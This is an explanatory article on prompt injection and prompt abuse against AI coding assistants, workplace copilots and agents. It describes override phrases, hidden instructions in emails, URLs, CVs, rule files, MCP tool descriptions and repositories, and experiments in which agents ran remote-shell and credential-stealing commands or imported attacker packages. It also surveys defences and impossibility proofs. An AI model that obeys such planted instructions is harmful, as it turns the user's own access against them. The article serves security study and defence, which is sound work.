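# Prompt abuse in AI coding assistants, workplace copilots and agents

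## What prompt abuse is and how these tools are built

Prompt abuse means giving an AI tool text written to make it do something that its owner or user did not intend. It works on tools built around large language models (LLMs), programs that take in text and continue it. A few sentences in plain English can be enough if the tool acts on them, so the attacker does not need an ordinary software bug. Three kinds of tool are especially exposed because they do more than chat. Coding assistants read and edit a software project and can often run commands on the programmer's machine. Workplace copilots answer questions from an organisation's emails, files and chats, using the access rights of whoever is asking. Agents work through a task by taking one action after another, with little or no human review of each step.

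### Three types of prompt abuse

Microsoft defines prompt abuse as deliberately crafting input to make an AI system do things it was not designed to do, such as trying to access sensitive information or overriding its built-in safety instructions. The company divides prompt abuse into direct override, extractive abuse and indirect prompt injection, and published a playbook for detecting these attacks in March 2026.

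In a direct override, the user tries to make the tool ignore its rules. Microsoft's example is an order to disregard all earlier instructions and print a confidential document in full. In extractive abuse, the user coaxes the tool into revealing data that the user should not see. The example here is "List all salaries in this file." A payroll manager could type the same request as part of ordinary work. It becomes abuse when the person asking has no right to the answer, so software that inspects only the wording has little basis for detecting it.

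In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in content that the tool will read later, such as an email, a web page or a code file. The model then follows them as if the user had given them. Microsoft cites a case involving Google's Gemini assistant, in which a calendar invitation contained the malicious instructions. When the user asked an innocuous question, Gemini read the invitation while preparing its answer.

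A user who attempts a direct override works from an account that the operator can log and close, but someone who plants an indirect injection needs no account because they use the victim's access. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruiting software that asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it for interview, so the candidate never touches the recruiter's system. David C compares the model to a confused deputy, a program that an outsider induces to use its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

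*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) classifies the routes by which such text reaches a model. An attacker can publish it on a website, in a social media post or in a code repository, and wait for a search to retrieve it. The paper reports that instructions on a web page could steer the Bing chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser even when the human reader could not see them. An attacker can also send the text directly by email. Sometimes users paste it into a chatbot themselves, after copying a passage from a website that has added an instruction without their noticing. If the model reads images, those can contain instructions too. Text that reaches the model by any of these routes is untrusted content, meaning that someone outside the organisation, or someone without the user's authority, could have written it. Even a harmless email from a stranger is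 untrusted content, because the label depends on who could have written the text, not on what it contains.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

People often use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. Simon Willison, the developer who coined "prompt injection", tried to separate them in a March 2024 post in the series *Prompt injection* (2025). He uses "jailbreaking" for attempts to defeat the safety filters built into a model itself. Prompt injection, in his usage, is an attack on an application built on top of a model, and it works because the application joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from elsewhere. He does not count an attack as prompt injection unless the two are combined.

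By that test, a direct override can be either a prompt injection or a jailbreak. A user who tells a translation app to write a poem about a pirate instead of translating has carried out a prompt injection, because the app sends the model the developer's instruction and the user's text together. A user who persuades a model with no application around it to explain something its maker trained it to refuse has jailbroken it.

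Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap, as Willison concedes. Many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the developer's instructions, where an injection can reach them, and some jailbreaking techniques also break defences against injection. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection (quoted in FireTail's *Prompt Injection*, 2025).

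Willison insists on the difference between prompt injection and jailbreaking because some vendors sell injection detectors trained on jailbreaking attempts. These detectors learn to spot requests that are objectionable in themselves. They would probably miss a request to find the latest sales figures and forward them to a given address, since the owner of an email assistant might ask for exactly that. The request becomes an attack only when it arrives inside a stranger's email.

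### History of the term

Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, before it had a name, according to the company's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. That September, Riley Goodside posted examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3, asked to translate a sentence into French, followed the instructions in the sentence instead. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues published the first systematic account of the indirect form and demonstrated it against Bing's chat, code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4. That August, OWASP (2023) ranked prompt injection, both direct and indirect,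 first in version 1.0 of its Top 10 for LLM applications, and it was still first in the August 2026 edition.

That first place reflects expert judgement more than a count of attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that a ranking by recorded incidents alone would have left prompt injection out of the 2026 top ten. OWASP argues that teams work hard to defend against injection, so few clean cases reach a public database and the public count understates the risk. This is plausible but difficult to check from outside, because the record looks the same whether a defence stopped an attack or nobody tried one.

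The evidence is firmer for excessive agency, OWASP's name for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job needs. It rose from sixth place to third in 2026. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity called it the risk for which expert opinion most clearly matches the incident record. It matters for prompt abuse because the harm an injected sentence can do depends on what the surrounding software lets the model do.

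### The common design

Coding assistants, copilots and agents share the same basic design. David C's recruiting system can illustrate it if we suppose the system can also send interview invitations.

Suppose a recruiter asks the system whether a candidate is worth meeting. The software fetches the candidate's CV from a folder and combines it with the recruiter's question and the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt). The result is the context, meaning all the text the model receives at one step. The context can also include other retrieved content and the results of earlier actions. The model generates more text from it, and if that text is an answer, the software displays it.

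The output may instead be a tool call, which is a request for the surrounding software to do something, such as run a command, read a file or send a message. In that case, the model writes the request in an agreed format, and ordinary software with real credentials sends the invitation through the mail server, which the model never accesses directly.

David C defines prompt injection in terms of a design in which developers combine their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt, then treat the response as if a robust boundary separated the two.

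The gathering step often relies on retrieval, a search that picks out relevant passages and adds them to the context. In the usual method, which Willison describes as quite a simple trick, the system searches for fragments of documentation related to the user's question, joins them to the question and sends the result to the model. Many of these searches rank passages by similarity of meaning, so they always return something, however poor the match. When a system that searched the documentation of Willison's own software was asked "What is the meaning of life?", it retrieved release notes containing an example instruction about a witty gerbil. The instruction had been written for another purpose, and it entered the context without any attack. Willison called the result an accidental indirect prompt injection.

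Text can also enter a prompt through a web address. In a scenario that Microsoft describes, a finance analyst receives a link to an article on a trusted news site. The attacker has added an instruction to the end of the link, after the # sign, asking for a very negative summary. Browsers do not send that part of an address to the website, so the site is unaffected and its owner cannot see the instruction. But when the analyst asks an AI tool to summarize the article, the tool puts the full address into the prompt and produces a slanted summary. No data leaves the company and no code runs, because this tool can only write summaries. An attacker could do more harm through a tool that can send messages or edit files.

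Anthropic's 2025 post *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". After each tool call, the software adds the result to the context, which the model reads before producing the next call. A web page that the agent opened at the third step can therefore still influence what it does at the thirtieth, unless the software has removed the page from the context.

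### How developers add tools

Developers used to write a new integration for each tool they connected to a model. In 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which replaces these separate integrations. The AAIF, a Linux Foundation project, describes MCP as one shared contract between models and external tools and data. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* calls it the de facto standard for connecting agents to business tools.

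In MCP, the application the user works in, such as a code editor, is called the host. It communicates with servers through connectors called clients. Each server can offer resources (data to read), prompts (reusable templates) and tools (functions for the model to call). A company might run one server for its files and another for its database, and connect to a third run by someone else.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the 28 July 2026 revision, says that a server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. But the host combines what the servers return, so a bug report that a stranger wrote can appear in the model's context next to confidential records from the company's database, even when the two come from isolated servers.

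The host is also responsible for obtaining consent. The version of the Model Context Protocol specification before that revision tells developers to treat tools as arbitrary code execution, to regard a tool's description of its behaviour as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server, and to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool. It adds that the protocol itself cannot enforce these principles. Two products that support MCP may therefore protect their users very differently. SecurityWeek reports that the July revision shifts still more of the responsibility for security onto developers and platform operators.

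Skills are a simpler way to extend an agent. A skill is a package of instructions for a particular kind of job, sometimes with code. According to the Agent Skills website, the agent loads the full instructions only when a task calls for them, then follows them and runs the bundled code if necessary. Anthropic developed the format and later released it as an open standard. Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, found the standard "deliciously tiny" and heavily under-specified.

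An agent is meant to follow the instructions in a skill, whereas it only needs to read an email. Anyone who installs a stranger's skill therefore lets that stranger write some of the agent's instructions. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) lists no review process for skills in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Extensions for GitHub Copilot, a competitor, go through a marketplace review.

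### The three kinds of tool compared

Coding assistants have changed the most. Maloyan and Namiot describe three generations: tools that suggested the next piece of code (2020 to 2022), tools that programmers could chat with (2022 to 2024), and current tools, which read files, run commands and browse the web with minimal oversight. The table compares the current generation with the other two kinds of tool. Products vary, so the entries describe typical cases.

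| | Coding assistant | Workplace copilot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Project files, code comments, documentation, bug reports, web pages | The organisation's emails, files and chats, including messages from outsiders | Whatever its tools return |
| Whose authority it uses | The programmer's, often on the programmer's own machine | That of the user who asks | That of the user, or of an account set up for it |
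| What it can do | Edit code, run commands, call outside services | Search, summarise and draft; in some products, send or change things | Make long series of tool calls of any kind it has access to |
| How much a person reviews | Some commands before they run, depending on the settings; code changes afterwards | The answer, but seldom the passages behind it | Little or nothing at each step |

The categories in these columns overlap. A coding assistant that its user leaves to work alone overnight is an agent, and a copilot becomes one when it can make tool calls in a loop without asking.

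A threat model is a structured account of who might attack a system, what they want, how they could reach it and what damage they could do. The system's owners use it to choose defences and decide how much risk to accept. For the tools in the table, the threat model has to include attackers who never log in and whose only contact with the system is text it may read.

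## Why a language model does not reliably separate instructions from data

In the example of the finance analyst's slanted news summary, the damage occurs while the tool builds its prompt. The table lists the parts of that prompt. Microsoft shows the request and the address, and the first and last rows are what a summarising tool would normally add.

| Part of the prompt | What it contains | Who wrote it |
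|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | How to summarise pages for users | The tool's developer |
| Request | Summarise the following link | The analyst, by clicking |
| Address, up to the # sign | The article's location | The news site |
| Address, after the # sign | An order to make the summary highly negative | The attacker |
| Article | The text of the page | The news site's journalists |

Only the middle column reaches the model. It arrives as a single sequence of tokens (short pieces of text, often whole words), and nothing in the sequence shows that a stranger wrote the fourth part. The attacker's order also fits with the request for a summary, because it describes what kind of summary to write, and a negative summary satisfies both.

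The developer can block this route by deleting everything after the # sign before building the prompt. But the same instruction could appear in the article or in a reader's comment beneath it, and the tool cannot delete the text it has to summarise.

### The comparison with a database query

SQL injection, the attack that gave prompt injection its name, starts from the same mistake of joining a command to a stranger's text. Suppose a recruiting site looks up candidates by a name that someone types into a form. Its software can build the database command in two ways:

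```
SELECT score FROM candidates WHERE name = '[typed text]'
SELECT score FROM candidates WHERE name = ?
```

In the first version, the software pastes the typed text between the quotation marks. If that text contains a quotation mark, the name ends early and the database treats the rest as part of the command. The second version is a parameterised query. The software sends the database a command containing a placeholder, and sends the typed text separately as the placeholder's value. The database interprets the command without using the typed text, which it can only compare with the stored names. If someone types a valid command, the database searches for a candidate with that name, so the defence doesn't depend on anyone recognising the attack.

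A language model has no equivalent step. David C writes that inside the model there is only ever the "next token". The model computes each new token from all the earlier ones together, so it never determines what the instructions are before taking in the data. A developer can add a sentence saying that the text below is only data, but that sentence is more text that influences the output, alongside whatever the attacker has written.

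### Why role labels do not settle the matter

Prompts for chat models contain reserved markers that show where the system prompt, a user's message or a tool's result begins and ends. Many developers also put outside content between delimiters, such as quotation marks or XML tags.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, object that these labels are themselves tokens, so an attacker can include copies of them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) makes the same point. This is a good objection to delimiters that a developer types by hand, but a weaker one to reserved markers, because the surrounding software can prevent outside text from producing them.

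Even a marker that nobody can forge helps only if the model's behaviour depends on it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then wrapped users' messages from 200 real conversations in the marker for tool results. Across four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, the probe still gave a 76 to 88% probability that the text came from a user, and never more than 20% that it was tool output.

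The style of the text outweighed its label. The later text appeared in a long system prompt, the less it registered on the probe as system text, and adding more system markers did not change this. Even stating plainly that a passage came from the user shifted the probe's reading toward user text.

Ye and colleagues then made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a file, varying only the text around the command. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the probe's score for the command as user text was lowest, and 70% of the time when it was highest. The researchers did not probe larger models, so these figures may not hold for the leading commercial ones.

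These results are consistent with how models learn their priorities. Developers train models to rank the system prompt above the user and the user above a web page, but this training only makes the preferred behaviour more probable, so it sometimes fails in a way that a parameterised query does not. Even at the bottom of that range, one attempt in fifty succeeded, and an attacker can usually try more than once.

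### The inherently confusable deputy

Writing for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C begins his argument by contrasting language models with databases and processors, which handle instructions and data differently. Engineers who repair an injection flaw in a database or processor are enforcing a distinction that already exists, but a language model has no such distinction to enforce. He says that detecting injections, training models to prefer real instructions and marking sections as data all "overlay a concept" on a technology that lacks it.

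He therefore suggests treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". An ordinary confused deputy might be a backup program that can read every file on a server and will copy any file a user names. An employee with no access to the payroll could ask the program for a copy of it. Engineers can fix this by making the program check the employee's own rights first, which is possible because each request comes from one identifiable person. A model's tool call, however, comes out of the whole context, to which the developer, the user and several strangers may have contributed, and ordinary software cannot tell from the call alone whose words produced it.

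David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection can be. System owners should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and if the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may be a poor use for a language model.

He is right to be cautious ("very possible", "a good chance"), because a model that only predicts the next token does not necessarily confuse instructions with data. It could in principle learn to always treat text according to its source when predicting tokens. But nobody can ensure this by training, or confirm it by testing, for every text that an attacker might write.

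### Injection as social engineering

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a December post about the company's browser agent, makes a similar forecast. It compares prompt injection to online scams and says the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI also concedes that the nature of the attack makes deterministic security guarantees challenging. The admission carries some weight because OpenAI had a commercial interest in saying something more reassuring about its own product.

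In one of the post's examples, an email planted in a test inbox contained an instruction to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email while working on the request and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) explains the comparison with scams. An early attack could be as simple as inserting an order to visiting AI agents into a Wikipedia article. As models became less vulnerable to these attacks, attackers began to borrow from social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away access or information. One example, reported by outside researchers in 2025, is an email that reads like routine correspondence about a company restructuring. Among ordinary action items, it mentions that the reader's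 assistant is fully authorised to collect an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system. The attack worked in 50% of tests when the user asked for research on that day's emails about a new employee process.

Most of that email would look normal in a real inbox. A reader deciding whether to act on it would have to know whether the restructuring is happening, whether the compliance system exists and whether the sender can authorise anything. A filter that inspects incoming text usually has none of this information. OpenAI compares the filter's task to detecting a lie, "often without necessary context".

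The company's preferred analogy is a customer service agent who can hand out refunds and gift cards. Some customers will lie to the agent, and some may make threats. The employer writes rules for the agent but expects some deception to succeed, so it also uses software to cap refunds.

The NCSC and OpenAI both recommend limiting the damage that a deceived model can do, but their accounts differ on what would solve the problem. A model that never treated a document's words as instructions would be safe if the problem lay only in parsing, but on OpenAI's account it could still be manipulated, because a document can mislead with false statements as well as commands. For example, a CV that lists an invented degree contains no instruction but may still win the candidate an interview.

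Models' judgement may improve as they become more capable, and OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human agent would. But greater capability does not by itself create a boundary between instructions and data.

### What is structural about the weakness

People who call the weakness structural may mean that current designs offer no guarantee against it, that attacks will stay frequent, or that no design could ever offer a guarantee. Some of these claims have much stronger evidence than others.

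Current designs do not guarantee that a model will separate instructions from data, and this is about as well established as anything in the field. The NCSC and OpenAI both accept it, and the role-marker experiments show one way in which the intended boundary fails. In June 2026, OWASP's Ariel Fogel still described prompt injection as an "unresolved problem" within generative AI architecture (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

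Attacks could become less frequent even if models never reliably separate instructions from data. SQL injection shows that the frequency of an attack may depend little on whether a complete defence exists. Parameterised queries stop SQL injection completely where developers use them. Yet The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* names Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among its victims in the 2010s, when many websites had not mitigated the risk. It took about a decade of breaches before better defaults made SQL injection rare.

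An imperfect defence can also stop most attempts. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. David C fears a wave of breaches like the earlier one, as companies build language models into most of their applications. Whether that happens depends as much on how carefully developers work as on the models, and measured success rates change from one model to the next.

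The broadest claim is that no design could provide a guarantee. Several formal results appear to support it, but each covers a narrower class of systems than its title might suggest.

### What the impossibility proofs assume

Pant and colleagues define a property they call semantic-faithful control. A model has it if its consequential decisions, such as whether to refuse or call a tool, depend only on the meaning of untrusted text, not on its wording or encoding. They argue in three steps that an ordinary model cannot guarantee this.

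A model begins by turning each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The same word gets the same embedding whether a developer or a stranger wrote it, and when the researchers compared collections of system prompts with 50,000 user messages, 62 to 82% of the tokens found in the prompts also occurred in the messages. Any test that tries to recover the author from such representations has, at best, an error rate of

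error = ½ (1 − TV)

if trusted and untrusted text are equally likely. TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations. It equals 1 when they do not overlap at all and 0 when they are identical, so any overlap leaves some error.

Untrusted text must influence the computation that selects the model's action, since otherwise the model could not use a document. An attacker can also express one meaning in an unlimited number of ways, through paraphrase, translation or odd encodings, and training covers only finitely many of them. Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing operating solely inside this computation, which handles both instructions and data, can guarantee that the model keeps the two separate.

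The last step shows that training cannot certify a model's behaviour on wordings it has not covered, but not that some wording will defeat a particular model. The property is also an odd proxy for safety, because a model that obeyed every planted instruction, however worded, would satisfy it. The theorem therefore has little bearing on OpenAI's restructuring email, which works through its plain meaning.

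The theorem's assumptions also leave large gaps, because it does not apply to designs that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, enforce limits on attention between the two, or let outside software decide on tool calls. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* has a similar scope. It argues that attackers have some chance of fooling any learned classifier that separates commands from data if the system keeps no record, verified by a trusted component, of where the text came from.

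Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. They proved, and checked in the proof assistant Lean, that no wrapper can have all of these properties:

- similar prompts receive similar rewrites (continuity);
- safe prompts pass through unchanged;
- every output is safe.

The argument treats prompts as points in a connected space. Each has a harm score that varies smoothly across the space, and a prompt counts as safe if its score is below a threshold. The wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged. Because the wrapper is continuous, it must also leave unchanged the prompts on the edge of the safe region, which score exactly at the threshold and so do not count as safe. If harm rises steeply enough beyond the edge, a whole region of unsafe prompts remains unsafe after rewriting.

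A filter that blocks some prompts is not continuous, so the proof does not apply to it. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude training, changes to the model's architecture, output checks and human review. Their framework gives each prompt a single harm score without tracking who wrote which part, so it does not address how a model confuses one source with another.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) concerns filters that run much faster than the model they protect. Its proof uses time-lock puzzles, which take a set amount of computation to open. A harmful request hidden in such a puzzle can get past a filter that runs too briefly to open it and reach a model that can open it. The proof assumes that the puzzles are secure, and it shows that a suitable model exists, but not that commercial models behave this way. It also covers harmful requests in general, not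 injected ones specifically.

None of these proofs rules out a model that receives a protected record of where each token came from. Researchers have begun to build such models.

### Models that mark the source of each token

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token draws information from earlier tokens according to an attention score. The basic score is q·k/√d. Here q is a list of numbers computed from the token that is drawing information, k is a list computed from the token that supplies it, and d is the length of the lists. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, point out that no term in this score reflects who wrote either token. They add one:

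score = q·k/√d + B(source of q, source of k)

The application labels every token with one of four sources: the operator, the model itself, the user (together with other permitted text) or untrusted content. B is a table with a number for each pair of sources. The numbers for the model's or the user's tokens drawing on untrusted ones start out large and negative, and training then adjusts the table. Zhang and colleagues report attack success rates near zero on four test sets, and resistance even to attackers who could see the model's weights.

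The method's training data makes it hard to know how it would perform in a real application. In the training examples, only the planted instruction was labelled untrusted, and the document around it counted as permitted text. In a real application, nothing marks where a planted instruction begins, so the application would have to label the whole web page as untrusted. If the model then draws very little from the page, it may summarise it badly.

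*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) marks data in the embedding. The method splits each data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by 90 degrees, so a word in a document has a different embedding from the same word in a request. The researchers then trained the models on ordinary tasks, without examples of attacks. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of instructions hidden in text, but only from 45% to 36% on another. When the researchers gave a planted instruction unrotated embeddings, the model carried out the instruction almost twice as often, which is good evidence that the rotation caused the drop in attack success.

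Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an early example of the separation that their theorem implies is necessary. Many attacks on ASIDE still succeed, so an impossibility theorem may not apply to a design that still has no security guarantee. ASIDE's rotation gives the model reliable information about which tokens are data, but how the model uses that information still depends on training.

*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective intervention. Each layer of a transformer contains many attention heads, which compute separate scores and specialise in different functions. The researchers train a set of gates for every head. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1 that scales how much weight the head gives to tokens from a particular source. One head can then almost ignore a web page while another still extracts facts from it.

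Shilov and colleagues tested the gates against a second model that they had trained to write injections. The highest attack success rate fell from 99% to 1% on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, and from 97% to 10% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. A different attack, which used full access to the model's internals, still reached a 50% success rate on GPT-OSS-20B, but it needed about three times as much computation as without the gates. The team says that no finite evaluation can establish security, because attackers can adapt once they have seen a defence.

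The gates had side effects. On one agent benchmark, Llama completed 18% of the ordinary tasks with the gates and 34% without them. In a test where GPT-OSS-20B had to summarise emails and flag any injected instructions, it flagged 3% of the injected instructions with the gates and 11% without them. Ignoring an attack without reporting it is safer than obeying it, but the user does not learn that the attack happened. When the same team adapted ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B, the model nearly lost the ability to make tool calls. It completed 10% of the tasks on one agent benchmark and almost none on three others.

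Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to buffer overflows, in which an attacker's data overruns its place in memory and the processor runs it as code. From 2003, processors could mark areas of memory as non-executable, but attackers got around this by reusing code that was already in the program. If models learn to ignore planted instructions, attackers may similarly plant false information so that the model achieves the attacker's goal by carrying out the user's own request.

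### Instructions that the user wants followed

These architectures work best when the model has no reason to follow instructions in outside documents. That is a reasonable assumption for summarizing a web page, but it doesn't hold for much of the work people give coding assistants and agents.

A programmer might ask a coding assistant to get an unfamiliar project running. The project's build notes list the packages to install, the settings to change and the commands to run. If the assistant treated the notes purely as data, it could describe these steps but not carry them out, so it could not get the project running. Shilov and colleagues give installing software as a case where strict separation does not apply. Their gates enforce a boundary that someone else has set but do not determine which instructions the user has authorised.

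The notes get their authority from the programmer's request, which leaves part of the task for a document to define, and users seldom say how much. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a harmless experiment that shows the difficulty. Two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, received an algebra quiz with a request for complete worked answers. The printed page had five questions and an optional challenge. One version of the file also contained a sixth problem, which was invisible on the page but would appear when software extracted the text. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the hidden problem anyway.

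It is hard to say that either assistant mistook data for instructions, because every question in a quiz is a kind of instruction and the request was to answer the quiz. A user looking at the page could not have known the hidden problem was there, and so could not have meant to include it. To recognise this, an assistant has to judge what the user intended, and an "untrusted" label cannot replace that judgement.

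A wrong judgement about build notes can do much more harm. Anyone who can edit the file can put a line that installs an attacker's program next to one that installs a necessary package, in the same format and under the same label.

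## How repository text becomes commands in coding assistants

When a coding assistant follows a malicious line in a project's build notes, the resulting command runs with the programmer's permissions. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) demonstrated this with Claude Code in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, published through 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems.

In their demonstration, a developer downloads an unfamiliar project from the code-sharing site GitHub and asks Claude Code to get it running. Claude Code reads the setup notes and installs the packages they list. When it tries to use the software, it gets an error message with instructions to run a setup command first. The notes recommend the same command, so Claude Code runs it. The command starts a script that fetches a value from an internet record the attacker controls and executes it. This opens a connection that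 lets the attacker type commands on the developer's machine, read the access keys stored there and install a way back in, while the developer sees two harmless-looking lines of output.

A careful reviewer might well question the script that fetches an outside value and executes it, since that script is in the project. But the reviewer could not know which command would arrive, because the attacker can change it at any time. Hall and Engelbrecht go too far in arguing that, because the harmful command never appears in the project, no scanner or human reviewer would catch this.

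A programmer who followed the notes by hand would have run the same script, but the assistant makes it less likely that anyone looks at the script first, because it treats the error as a routine obstacle. Hall and Engelbrecht want tools to show developers everything a setup command will run, including anything it fetches. Their post describes one working demonstration and includes no success rate or response from Anthropic.

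### Who can write what the assistant reads

Besides build notes, an assistant reads other texts while it works, including issues (bug reports and requests posted on a project's page), pull requests (proposed changes to the code) and rule files (standing instructions for assistants working on the project).

| Text | Who can write it | What the developer normally sees |
|---|---|---|
| Rule files | Anyone whose changes the project accepts, or the author of a rule file the developer downloads | An ordinary file, often too long for anyone to check line by line |
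| Code, documentation and file names | The project's contributors | The text, except for characters that display as nothing |
| Issues and pull requests | On a public project, usually anyone with an account | The formatted page, which leaves out hidden HTML |
| Error reports | Anyone who can trigger or send one | Often only the assistant's account of the error |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the MCP server | Often little more than the tool's name |
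| Skills | Whoever published the skill | Files that the developer could open but seldom does |

Rule files matter particularly because assistants are supposed to obey them and developers share them widely. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) took its test material from a public collection of rule files for the code editor Cursor. The collection had more than 33,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, at the time.

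Tool descriptions are harder for a developer to check. An MCP server sends the model a description of each tool, which guides when and how the model calls it. Maloyan and Namiot recount a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs, in which the description of an ordinary data-fetching tool included an instruction to read the user's cloud credentials and send them with the request. A server's operator can also change a tool after the user has approved it, so checking it at installation may not be enough.

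### The AIShellJack experiments

Liu and colleagues built AIShellJack, a testing system that measures how often a poisoned rule file leads to a harmful command. They based its 314 payloads, which cover 70 techniques, on attackers' commands from an open library of security tests. The library follows MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real intruders use. Most payloads described the intended action in ordinary technical language and left the assistant to work out the command.

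The researchers inserted each payload into an otherwise normal rule file and placed the file in one of five real projects, two in Python and one each in TypeScript, C++ and JavaScript. AIShellJack then opened the project, prompted the assistant to reorganise the code according to the rules, and recorded the commands it ran. The researchers tested Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code 1.102, both from mid-2025, with automatic approval switched on so that commands ran without anyone confirming them.

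When Cursor chose the model automatically, attack success rates ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across the five projects. The researchers also compared tools and models on the TypeScript project.

| Tool | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% |
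| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Gemini was the more vulnerable of the two named models in Cursor and the less vulnerable in Copilot. The success rate of attacks against it differed by almost 36 percentage points between the tools, so the software around a model can matter more than the choice of model. Quoting one of these rates for "Gemini" or "Cursor" alone makes little sense.

Results also varied with the attacker's goal. Averaged over the five projects in Cursor's automatic mode, commands that surveyed the machine succeeded 91.1% of the time. Attempts to steal credentials succeeded 68.2% of the time, and attempts to gain lasting access 62.7%. Attempts to send data out succeeded least often, at 55.6%, though only nine payloads tried this. Surveying commands probably did well because they resemble normal work, in which an assistant often lists files and checks which programs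 are installed.

AIShellJack counted an attack as successful if the assistant ran a command that partly matched the intended one, even if the attack then stalled. Two researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 runs by hand. They agreed with the software's classification in 99.1% of cases and found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had done everything intended. A stricter count would lower the reported success rates by about a tenth. Commands were approved automatically, so the rates measure how often the assistant issued a harmful command. A developer who read each command before it ran might have stopped many of them.

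In other respects, the experiment may understate the danger. In a smaller test with 20 payloads, between 15 and 19 attacks succeeded however the developer's request was worded, but changing the text around the payload produced anywhere from 0 to 19 successes. The main experiment used only one plain template, so an attacker who tried several might do better.

The assistants also adapted to the machine they were on. When the payload was a request for cloud credentials, Cursor first searched the whole disk, then narrowed the search to the users' home folders and looked in the folder where such credentials are usually kept. The attacker could leave these details to the assistant, whereas ordinary malware follows a fixed script and may fail on an unfamiliar system.

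Removing the assistant's command-line access would not eliminate the risk, because developers run the code it writes. In a further test, the researchers used payloads to instruct Cursor to put the harmful action into one of the project's own program files. The file contained potentially malicious code in 277 of 314 attempts.

### What is known of newer versions

The versions that Liu and colleagues tested are well over a year old, and nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment on current ones. Two studies from October 2026 address some of the same questions with newer tools or models.

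*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that is harder to notice. The researchers' poisoned rule files made the assistant replace a popular software package with a lookalike from the attacker. The developer would see working code with one slightly altered package name, and the attacker's code would run with the rest of the program. The researchers used harmless packages on a private server.

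The main experiment ran five open models in OpenHands, an open-source agent framework, with manual confirmation switched off. The assistant imported the wrong package in 79% of tasks on average. In 68%, the finished program also ran and called the attacker's package. These rates depended on an automated search that rewrote the injected text over many rounds. A standard handwritten injection led the assistant to import the wrong package in only 15% of tasks, because a single sentence tends to have little effect alongside a long rule file and the agent's other instructions.

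Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, tested two commercial products in their default configurations: OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4-mini, and Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither model was the newest by then. The attacker controlled a service that the developer's program had to communicate with, and put instructions in the service's error messages. Across ten goals, the attacks succeeded in 61.3% of trials on Codex and 58.7% on Claude Code.

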